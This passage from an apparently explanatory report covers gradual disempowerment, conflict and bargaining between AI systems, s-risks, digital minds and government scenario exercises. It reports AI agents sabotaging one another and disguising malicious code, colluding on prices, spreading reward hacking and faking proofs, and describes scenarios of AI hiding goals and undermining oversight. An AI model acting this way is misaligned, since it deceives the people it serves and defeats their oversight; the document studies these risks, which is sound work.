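The more optimistic objection is that democratic governments would deal with these problems as they have dealt with others. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib compared the pessimists to Karl Marx. Marx correctly saw that industrialisation pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee that democracies would build welfare states and break up monopolies such as Standard Oil, or that workers would eventually become far richer. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the details, such as a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians. Goldstein and Salib still think institutions may need radical changes, for example to stop someone from copying an AI voter millions of times.

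The comparison is of limited help. The miner's descendants did well because the new economy needed people for new jobs. If AI can also do the new jobs, that need would disappear, and democratic institutions would have to manage without it, which they have never had to do on this scale.

Davidson argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would also decide which cultural products succeeded, even if AI made all of them. Davidson accepts that a few owners could end up with most of the wealth, but sees no reason why they would let themselves lose power too. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would see the danger and could agree to avoid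 it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Proponents reply that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend it. Duvenaud also cites the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. These examples show that a rich and powerful group can lose its position without losing its property. They are weaker examples of peaceful decline, since English kings gave up much of their power only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

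Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. People who live entirely on investments or a basic income cannot earn back lost savings the way a worker can. Consumers' preferences come partly from culture, so if AI produced most of it, AI would influence what people bought. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but admits to having no decisive argument against the possibility that people could keep a small share forever.

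Davidson's notes include a version in which coordination fails. About 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapt the models for sale. People who give AI more freedom get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify giving it that freedom, such as that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. They also prefer AI that plays down the long-term danger, so warnings from more careful people look like attacks. The AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, though still less convincing than a coup or takeover.

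The disagreement matters most for deciding when to act. Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual loss of influence can wait, because the problem will be better understood once it has begun, and better AI will be available to help solve it. But a coup may be impossible to reverse once it is visible. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people may have lost the means to respond by the time they agree that something is wrong. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if someone can detect the decline early enough to respond.

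### Attempts to measure it

There is no accepted measure of how much influence people have lost to AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux from April 2026, proposes a measure based on "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

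On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten is still entirely human, and one person backed by both AI systems can outvote the other two people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the size, distribution and make-up of such coalitions over time. In the extreme case, a single minimal coalition would decide everything.

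People can also lose influence while keeping all their decision-making positions. Moon and Boudreaux call one form of this agenda control, in which AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide. Counting the humans on a board would not reveal this loss.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of actual use, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It measured only whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. For example, some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

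The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users also rated conversations with these problems more favorably than average, so training models on users' ratings could make the problems worse.

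A separate sample of user feedback suggests that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. The classifier is also fairly rough. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "mild" case as "moderate" would still count as agreement.

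These figures are weak evidence about humanity's influence over society. Someone could have accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still have no influence over how the economy works. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will gradually reflect their values less.

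*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, defines an index of disempowerment for one person who takes advice from an AI system. The index is the value the person could have achieved alone minus the value they can expect with the adviser, both judged by their original goals. If they could have achieved 100 alone and can now expect 80, the index is 20. The model leaves out advice that changes the person's goals, which is how disempowerment through culture would work.

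Other projects collect indicators for society as a whole. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and government, and Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But figures on AI use are hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may be more powerful than before, because they can build more of what they want.

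The same post suggests testing people who supervise AI more directly, by sending them some decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. In the benefits office, an inspector could slip a few plainly wrong refusals into the pile each month. If officials signed them all, their approval would be a formality, however many officials the office still employed. The test would not catch every failure, since an official might notice a mistake and still sign for fear of being held liable for the delay.

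## Conflict between AI systems, extreme suffering and mistreated digital minds

AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if they obey their owners. For example, if two governments want incompatible things, their AI systems could fight each other on their behalf. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, and it might make governments more willing to hand their negotiations and weapons over to AI.

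Very capable AI systems might go to war even though war wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. Political scientists have found reasons why even rational states can fail to reach a settlement, and most of these reasons would also apply to AI.

### Why capable agents might fight

Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that rational opponents should almost always have a settlement available that both prefer to war. Suppose two AI systems bargain on behalf of their owners over a prize worth 100, such as a large stock of computer chips. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but each side loses 10 from the fighting, win or lose. If both agree that each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects (0.5 × 100) − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40, such as 55 and 45, is better for both.

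No deal is possible if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects (0.7 × 100) − 10 = 60 from fighting and will refuse anything less. Together they demand at least 120, but there is only 100 to divide. With these costs, both sides can gain from a settlement only if their estimates add up to less than 120%. Higher costs leave more room for error. If fighting cost each side 25, each would accept 45, so they could settle despite the same optimism.

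If two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, at least one side must be wrong. Rational opponents who shared everything they knew would arrive at the same estimate and could then reach a deal. Fearon argues that they often fail to share what they know because each can gain by misleading the other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Revealing this might have won Japan concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe it, and the details could have helped them prepare.

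Warnings that are easy to give have the same weakness, since a bluffing country would give them too. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering" from Russia and gave the warning little weight. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

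War can also start between opponents who agree about their chances of winning. Suppose both sides in the chip dispute put the odds at 50%, and one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. It thinks fighting is equally likely to cost its rival 10 or 40. A demand for 60 is safe, because even a rival with low costs would accept the remaining 40. A rival with high costs would accept as little as 10, so a demand for 90 succeeds half the time and leads to war the other half. If the demanding side expects 40 from war, the larger demand yields an average of (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 40) = 65. That is more than the safe 60, so a rational system would accept a 50% chance of war.

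*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that conflict between AI systems comes from the agents' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix it. However, AI systems have some unusual ways to build trust. One system might let another inspect its code, or reveal a secret only after a guarantee that the other will not exploit it.

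### Promises and threats

Even when neither side has secrets, a settlement can fail because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose one country has a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance next year, because its rival is improving its AI faster. If victory is worth 100 and the losses from fighting are 10, fighting now is worth (0.7 × 100) − 10 = 60 to the declining country. The rising country would promise it 65 forever to avoid war. But next year, fighting will be worth only (0.3 × 100) − 10 = 20 to the declining country, so the rising country could break the agreement and offer little more than 20. If nobody can enforce the promise, the declining country does better to attack now.

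Fast AI progress could make this problem much worse, because the balance of power could shift within months, and a country that expected to fall behind would have little time to negotiate.

Some prizes, such as control of a single communications network, are also hard to divide. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how two sides could settle such a dispute without a war. If both trust a simulation that gives one of them a 70% chance of winning, they can hold a lottery with those odds. The loser still has to honour the result, so Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really disputes about commitment.

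An ability to make binding promises would therefore prevent some wars, but it also makes threats more dangerous. In one of Clifton's examples, a target who gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a threatener who is free to choose will not do it, and a target who understands this will refuse. But if the threatener has bound itself in advance to carry out the threat, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 10. An AI system might bind itself by rewriting its own code or by building a successor that cannot back down.

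Each side then has a reason to commit first. Clifton compares this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, two AI systems that make incompatible commitments before learning of each other's could both carry out their threats. The Soviet Union made a similar commitment during the Cold War with its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

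Transparency lets one country object to another's doomsday device while the device is still being built. But it also gives countries a reason to make dangerous commitments, because an irrevocable commitment only puts pressure on a rival who can see it.

The risk of conflict also depends on the number of powerful actors. A single dominant actor would have no rival of similar strength to fight, which Clifton considers an initial, though not decisive, reason to prefer that outcome. But it is also close to the outcome that safeguards against AI-enabled coups try to prevent. Splitting advanced AI among several independent developers or countries makes a coup harder but leaves more parties who have to reach agreements. A policy that considered only coups or only conflict could easily make the other danger worse.

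### Experiments with interacting agents

Conflict is one kind of multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems rather than from any one alone. Hammond and colleagues divide these risks by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions | Two models, one trained on American driving rules and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. |
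| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that all of them would prefer | In simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54% of the time. |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. |

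These examples involve fairly old systems, and newer ones behave differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

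How these fights ended depended on the model. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, a recent model, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked out their opponents before making peace, so better models were not simply more peaceful.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to see which language produced the fastest software. The losers accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. This resembles Clifton's lottery, because the agents replaced a destructive fight with a less harmful way to choose a winner. However, one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. A government also might not want an AI negotiator that abandoned its users' instructions as the losers did, and could train it to concede less readily.

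The experiment is weak evidence about wars between rational opponents. These agents fought largely because they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and they often stopped once they understood the situation. Greater intelligence should help with such mistakes. Fearon's theory concerns a harder case, in which both sides understand the situation but gain from hiding information or breaking promises. The truces therefore don't show that the same models would make peace if they were fighting over something their owners badly wanted.

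The ability to cooperate that helps AI systems avoid conflict can also harm outsiders. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without direct communication, by watching a public list.

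Bad behaviour can also spread without any bargaining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit honest code or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade cheating by writing code designed to pass it.

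In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. This may be because a rejected cheat still showed them how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always persist. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not cheat in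 any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments, involving a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the theorem became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

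All of this is far milder than the extreme case. Vaid's agents cheated on programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Anthropic's agents fought over one server, had no weapons or territory to defend, and could ask a human to settle the dispute. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective with goals of its own that posed an obvious risk.

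Since then, groups of agents have affected real systems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses cases in which agents coordinated without permission during security tests, and one in which human attackers divided a harmful task among many agents so that each part looked harmless. These cases support the claim that a group can be unsafe even if each member passes its own safety tests, which is more modest than the claim that AI systems will go to war with each other. Developers rarely check for this. Apart from some basic tests of one Anthropic model, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

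Existing rivalries between states are probably the more plausible source of a large conflict. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interactions between AI agents could make it harder to predict how a cyber incident will escalate. US federal documents barely mentioned multi-agent risks as of January 2026, but in August 2026 the Australian Department of Industry (2026) published a detailed report on risks and controls in multi-agent systems.

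### Suffering on a vast scale

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk worry about conflict partly because carrying out some threats could be worse than ordinary destruction. An AI system seeking concessions from an opponent who cares about others could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds, and might do so if bargaining failed.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. It differs from extinction, which would end human suffering. Suffering on this scale could occur even in a future with a thriving economy and many happy people.

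Digital minds might be able to suffer, and people could copy them as easily as other programs and run them faster than human brains. This is the main reason to think that suffering could grow so much. Suppose, for illustration, that one computer ran a million such minds at 100 times human speed. It would produce 100 million years of experience every year, and 80 such computers would match the combined experience of the eight billion people now alive. At that scale, the total suffering could become very large without anyone settling another planet.

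*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, made an early case for giving the subject priority. It argued that suffering on this scale is bad on almost any moral view, and that people concerned with the long-term future were paying far more attention to extinction. The suffering could result from accident, conflict or malice, and each requires different safeguards.

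Accidental suffering would be a side effect of something else that people or AI systems wanted, and it could happen without anyone being cruel. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), discuss AI systems that run detailed simulations of conscious beings, or that contain parts which can themselves suffer. Tobias Baumann, who wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), compares such cases with factory farming. Most people who buy cheap meat do not want animals to suffer, but they want the meat, and the animals cannot object. Better knowledge of which systems can suffer, and rules against building them carelessly, might prevent such accidents.

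Partial success at alignment could also cause extreme suffering by accident. An AI system indifferent to humans might kill everyone, while one that had learned most human values but got an important detail wrong might keep huge numbers of people alive in terrible conditions. Clifton leaves open whether such a near miss is more likely than a complete departure from human goals. If near misses are fairly likely, some work that lowers the chance of extinction could raise the chance of extreme suffering.

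In a conflict, suffering would serve a strategic purpose, so knowing that AI can suffer would not help prevent it and might even help someone make threats. Bargaining methods and limits on dangerous commitments are more relevant. Malice requires someone who wants others to suffer, such as a sadistic dictator whose rule AI has made permanent. The best protection is probably to prevent anyone from gaining that much power, so many of the safeguards against AI-enabled coups would help.

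### Objections to making s-risks a priority

Many people will find all of this too unlikely to plan for. Digital minds would have to be capable of suffering, someone would have to create them in vast numbers, and nobody would intervene. If one gave the first two steps a 30% chance each and the last a 10% chance, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 0.9%. Baumann and others reply that there are several routes to such an outcome, so rejecting one of them does not dispose of the rest. Factory farming also shows that a society can tolerate suffering among billions of creatures. This reply makes it hard to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't provide a reliable probability. Neither the 2020 survey of existential scenarios nor the 2026 Delphi study included a separate category for s-risks. (Whether great severity can make up for a low probability is a question for a later section.)

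Another objection is that nobody knows what would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that making AI systems more cooperative is useful whatever one thinks about suffering. It has also studied specific methods, including what Clifton and Baumann call surrogate goals. Suppose a company's AI negotiator protects valuable medical records. The company trains it to respond to threats against a worthless digital token exactly as it would to threats against the records, and makes the token slightly easier to attack. An extortionist now has a reason to threaten the token instead. If the negotiator gives in, the company loses as much as before, but if the negotiator refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the company loses only the token.

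This works only if the extortionist believes that the negotiator cares about the token. If the company started refusing every demand because it no longer had anything to lose, the extortionist would go back to threatening the records. The method is attractive because it can reduce the damage from a failed negotiation without changing who wins. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the general idea a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in bargaining strategy that leaves everyone better off whatever their original strategies were.

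If such methods are good for everyone, advanced AI might discover them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this is likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, because AI systems or the people directing them might first make commitments that rule these methods out. That possibility is a reasonable argument for a modest research programme, but a less persuasive one for a large share of a government's AI budget, since the research helps only if advanced AI would have failed to find the methods alone. Clifton also warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more effective.

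The last common objection is that prioritizing s-risks depends on unusual values. People who think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness may consider s-risks worse than extinction, while people who put great value on a long and happy future may rank extinction first because it would eliminate that future. Althaus and Gloor can fairly reply that neither group would welcome vast suffering, so both should want some work on preventing it. The disagreement is therefore about how much to spend, particularly where a measure reduces one danger but increases the other.

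Few organisations work on s-risks, so the subject is probably neglected even among people who study catastrophes. But most of the proposed methods are still theoretical.

### Two ways to be wrong about digital minds

Much of the argument about s-risks depends on whether software can suffer. A digital mind is an AI system that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. People could mistreat systems that matter morally, or give protection and status to systems that feel nothing.

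Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues described both errors in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon matter morally, because they were conscious or because they had "robust agency", the ability to set and pursue goals through planning and reasoning. They did not claim that any existing system was conscious. Some scientific theories link consciousness to particular ways of processing information, such as a central "workspace" that shares information among specialised parts. If one of these theories is right, engineers could build the relevant structure without meaning to create a conscious machine.

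The paper recommended that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. These steps are modest, and none requires giving an AI system rights.

Asking an AI system whether it can suffer is not enough to find out. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel it. Developers can also train them to affirm or deny that they are conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness* (2025), warns that millions of users may wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots that imitate people. He also thinks that a very different form of consciousness might arise in AI, and that current theories are too immature to rule it out. People could therefore sympathize with an AI companion that begs its user not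 to leave but feels nothing, and overlook a conscious system that controls a warehouse and never speaks.

Mistakes in either direction about whether AI systems can suffer could be extremely harmful. If a company ran millions of copies of a system that suffered, it could do more harm in a year than many tyrants did in their lifetimes. If governments gave rights to systems that felt nothing, people could lose money, political power or safety for no benefit. It would be especially dangerous to give a misaligned system the right not to be switched off.

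Safety work can conflict with protecting AI models that might matter morally. Developers deceive models about their situation during tests, monitor them constantly, and retrain them when they behave badly. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims point out in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that some of these practices would be ethically troubling if the models mattered morally. Abandoning the practices would be reckless while models still break into real systems during tests. It would be more sensible to look for safety methods that would also be acceptable if the models turned out to matter, and to record what would have to change if the evidence for their moral status became stronger.

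Pope Leo XIV objected to AI personhood on different grounds, telling AI scientists on October 30, 2026, that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). If an AI system could be a legal person, a company might blame the system for a harmful decision the company had allowed it to make, which would be a problem even if the system were conscious.

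But the objection does not settle how people should treat AI. Cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons, and corporations are legal persons although nobody thinks they feel pain. A government could accept the Pope's argument, deny every AI system personhood, and still ban companies from building systems that are likely to suffer.

US federal documents still did not address AI welfare as of January 2026, but some companies had taken small steps. In August 2025, Anthropic allowed two of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and that November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models. Also in 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, argued that developers should avoid building AI that appears conscious. The two approaches are compatible, since a company can stop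 its chatbots from simulating feelings while it investigates whether any of its systems have them.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work on the rights of digital beings before rapid progress makes careful discussion difficult. This work can start early without granting rights early. A company can store an old model cheaply and delete it later if it turns out not to matter, but it could never recover a model it had destroyed. Granting votes or property to AI systems would be much harder to undo, particularly if they used their new power to keep it.

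## How scenario exercises find or miss dangers

Most arguments about AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, conflict between AI systems and the suffering of digital minds come from a few researchers reasoning from theory. Governments more often look for future dangers by writing scenarios and testing their plans against them. The best-known scenario exercises for AI all include systems that escape human control. These exercises cover coups much less well, and none describes suffering on a vast scale.

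Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND, an American research institute, in the 1960s. Businesses adopted it after Shell used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. They value the method because it lets people prepare for events that are plausible but not necessarily likely. It should therefore be useful to people worried about neglected catastrophes, provided the scenarios include those catastrophes.

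### From uncertainties to stories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains its method in enough detail to follow. The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts, in six steps:

1. They chose five uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics.
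2. For each, they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030 and treated these as the ends of an axis.
3. They combined the extremes, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible worlds.
4. They compared the outcomes with one another and threw out worlds that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
5. The experts voted for the five worlds they considered most diverse and informative.
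6. The team turned each of the five into a full narrative.

Planners call this method of combining outcomes and cross-checking them "morphological analysis". It saves a lot of work, because one judgement about a pair of outcomes can rule out many worlds. If the experts decide that very capable AI could never be cheap and open to everyone, they can discard all eight worlds that contain this pair, whatever happens on the other three axes. But if that judgement is wrong, they have mistakenly discarded a quarter of the possibilities.

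For the June 2026 update, the office kept most of this framework, rewrote the evidence and the stories, and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Six axes with two extremes each allow 64 combinations, but the update again has five scenarios. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

Departments then test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario. Suppose the British government wants an American company's AI to run its benefits offices. In "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows, the plan might save some money, though people would still have to step in occasionally. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies dominate the market and a country's access to the best systems can depend on its foreign policy, so the plan would give Washington leverage over British welfare payments. In "Take-Off", Britain gets the leading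 systems months after the US government does, and the best of them secretly works against its operators. Keeping enough trained staff to run the offices without AI would cost more, but the plan would then hold up better in all three scenarios.

### What the UK scenarios contain

The Take-Off scenario describes an AI takeover in detail. The leading system develops goals during training that nobody intended. It hides them, sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and gains control of critical systems because governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings. The Government Office for Science adds that the most extreme version could threaten human existence.

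The table shows what the same five scenarios contain on the less familiar dangers.

| Danger | What the five scenarios contain |
| --- | --- |
| AI-enabled coup | Nothing. Take-Off comes closest, with a partnership between the US government and leading companies that holds "extreme power", but nobody seizes a state. |
| Gradual disempowerment | A few sentences. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less, and the outlook to 2040 expects them to become "increasingly disempowered". |
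| Conflict between AI systems | No AI systems fight or bargain over rival goals. "Cascading multi-agent failures" appear in a list of causes in the scenario "Open Frontier", and in Take-Off automated decisions could escalate a war between states. |
| Extreme suffering | Nothing. |
| Digital minds | One clause in Take-Off, where some people argue for AI rights on the grounds that machines are conscious. |

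Gradual disempowerment gets more coverage than the table may suggest, because Take-Off also describes people approving recommendations they barely understand. But the office treats this mainly as a way for a misaligned system to gain more room to act. Only the sentence about 2040 addresses the worry Kulveit and colleagues raise, that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it.

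### Where a strange scenario drops out

Planners are most likely to miss a strange but severe scenario at the first step, when they choose the uncertainties. If no axis corresponds to a danger, it will be missing from all 64 worlds without anyone having to judge it implausible.

Coups are a good example, because the distribution axis measures how many companies and countries have advanced AI and how easily the public can use it, but not how many people inside a government control it. A country where the president alone commands the army's AI would get the same score as one where the legislature and courts share control. Digital minds have no axis, since none of the six uncertainties concerns whether AI systems can have experiences. The office acknowledges that it chose a "techno-political framing" and that the axes do not focus on effects on society.

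Because the scenarios end in 2030, they understate slow dangers in particular. Each axis runs between outcomes that experts consider plausible by that year, so a loss of influence that takes until 2045 to unfold will look mild wherever it appears.

An exercise's axes can be suitable for describing a danger, yet the exercise can still miss it because nobody selects the combination of values it depends on. A leader who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would need extremely capable and reliably obedient systems. No scenario in the 2026 set has this combination. Take-Off, the only one with top marks for capability, gets the lowest mark for security. Its closest predecessor in the 2023 set scored 4 out of 5 for safety, but the office lowered this to 1 when it merged in another scenario about misbehaving AI. The merger made sense because the two overlapped, but it removed the high-safety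 version of the scenario, where a coup using well-behaved AI would have been easiest to notice.

Voting favours scenarios that many people find moderately interesting over those that a few people find alarming. Suppose 70 experts each choose five of the 13 worlds. The average world gets 70 × 5 / 13, or about 27 votes. If ten experts are convinced that one strange world would be the worst, and nobody else picks it, it gets ten votes and is eliminated. Asking the experts for a diverse set helps a little, though most of them may still reject an unusual scenario because they find it silly.

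Including hopeful scenarios for balance leaves less room for dangers too. The office filled the gap left by the merger with "Augmented Growth", a mostly hopeful scenario in which people keep their jobs and allies agree on safety standards. This was a reasonable choice, because a set made up entirely of disasters would be little use to a department planning ordinary services, but it used one of only five places, which could have gone to a danger.

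The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do in response to AI, so that departments can test their own policies against them. As a result, the British government is never the source of the danger. A scenario in which a prime minister used AI to escape Parliament's control would fit badly with this rule, and civil servants might in any case be reluctant to publish it.

Organisations that use a published set of scenarios can drop more of them. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be advanced and used only three of the five scenarios for its own exercise. It left out Open Frontier, which has the most widespread malicious use of AI and is the only scenario that mentions multi-agent failures.

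The office recommends that departments ask how unexpected shocks would affect each scenario, including events that nobody thinks will happen. This gives them a way to add dangers that the scenarios missed, such as a coup. However, the office's own example of an event nobody expects is a favorable one, in which everyone supports the industry's safety standards.

### What a similar method found in Brussels' favourite worries and beyond

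The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also used morphological analysis, and it published a list of what it had left out. The team started with 25 parameters, kept nine, and treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions allow 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds.

A parameter stayed on the list only if it was neither a distant cause nor a mere consequence of the others. This test removed two parameters that matter here. One was whether at least half of Americans perceive AI systems as conscious, which the team dropped because it seemed mostly to affect the chance and details of an international safety agreement. The other was whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which the team considered a likely result of superintelligent AI and so not a separate factor. Both decisions make sense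 for explaining how the future unfolds, but catastrophes are consequences almost by definition, so the scenario writers have to add back the ones this test removes.

CFG also describes four rules for discarding combinations, which would leave 210 of the 512 worlds if applied strictly. One rule drops worlds in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. The team considered such worlds plausible, but it wanted to keep the number manageable and thought policymakers had more to learn from worlds with misuse. A scenario set can therefore leave out a world that its creators consider plausible.

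After grouping what remained into about ten narratives and consulting 20 outside experts, the team arrived at five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) contains several dangers that the British set lacks or barely mentions:

- In "Silicon blackmail", a few American companies control AI so completely that they can threaten to leave the European Union unless it weakens its rules. Brussels refuses, the companies start to pause their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential systems running. Nobody breaks into anything or fires a shot.
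- In "The cognitive revolution", people become healthier and richer under AI management but lose the ability to shape or understand their society, and many withdraw from politics. Some countries grant AI systems formal rights.
- In "Loss of control", most of the world's advanced AI systems turn out to be misaligned, each with different goals. They avoid open conflict for fear of destroying each other, and negotiate in secret until they agree to build a joint successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their aims.

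The last of these is close to the bargaining that Clifton and others study. The bargaining succeeds, but the outcome is still bad for humans. By 2196, only 220 million are left, living comfortably in zones they are not allowed to leave.

None of these developments follows directly from the nine parameters. AI rights even reappear in a story after the team had dropped public belief in AI consciousness from the list. Writing the stories can therefore reveal dangers that the analysis missed, especially if the writers follow events for long enough. Expert criticism can do the same. CFG's arms race scenario originally ended in war, and reviewers persuaded the team to add a version in which rival blocs live with a tense standoff.

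CFG still has no coup by a person or small group, although its "Diplomacy" scenario comes near one. American officials discover that an AI system being tested for military planning keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that built it. This would be an obvious start to a story about hidden loyalties, but the plot moves on to a different system that escapes and steals about $140,000.

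### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows one fictional American company almost month by month instead of combining axes. The company's AI takes over the work of AI research, and China steals one of the company's models. In autumn 2027, a small committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using a system that some of the company's researchers believe is misaligned.

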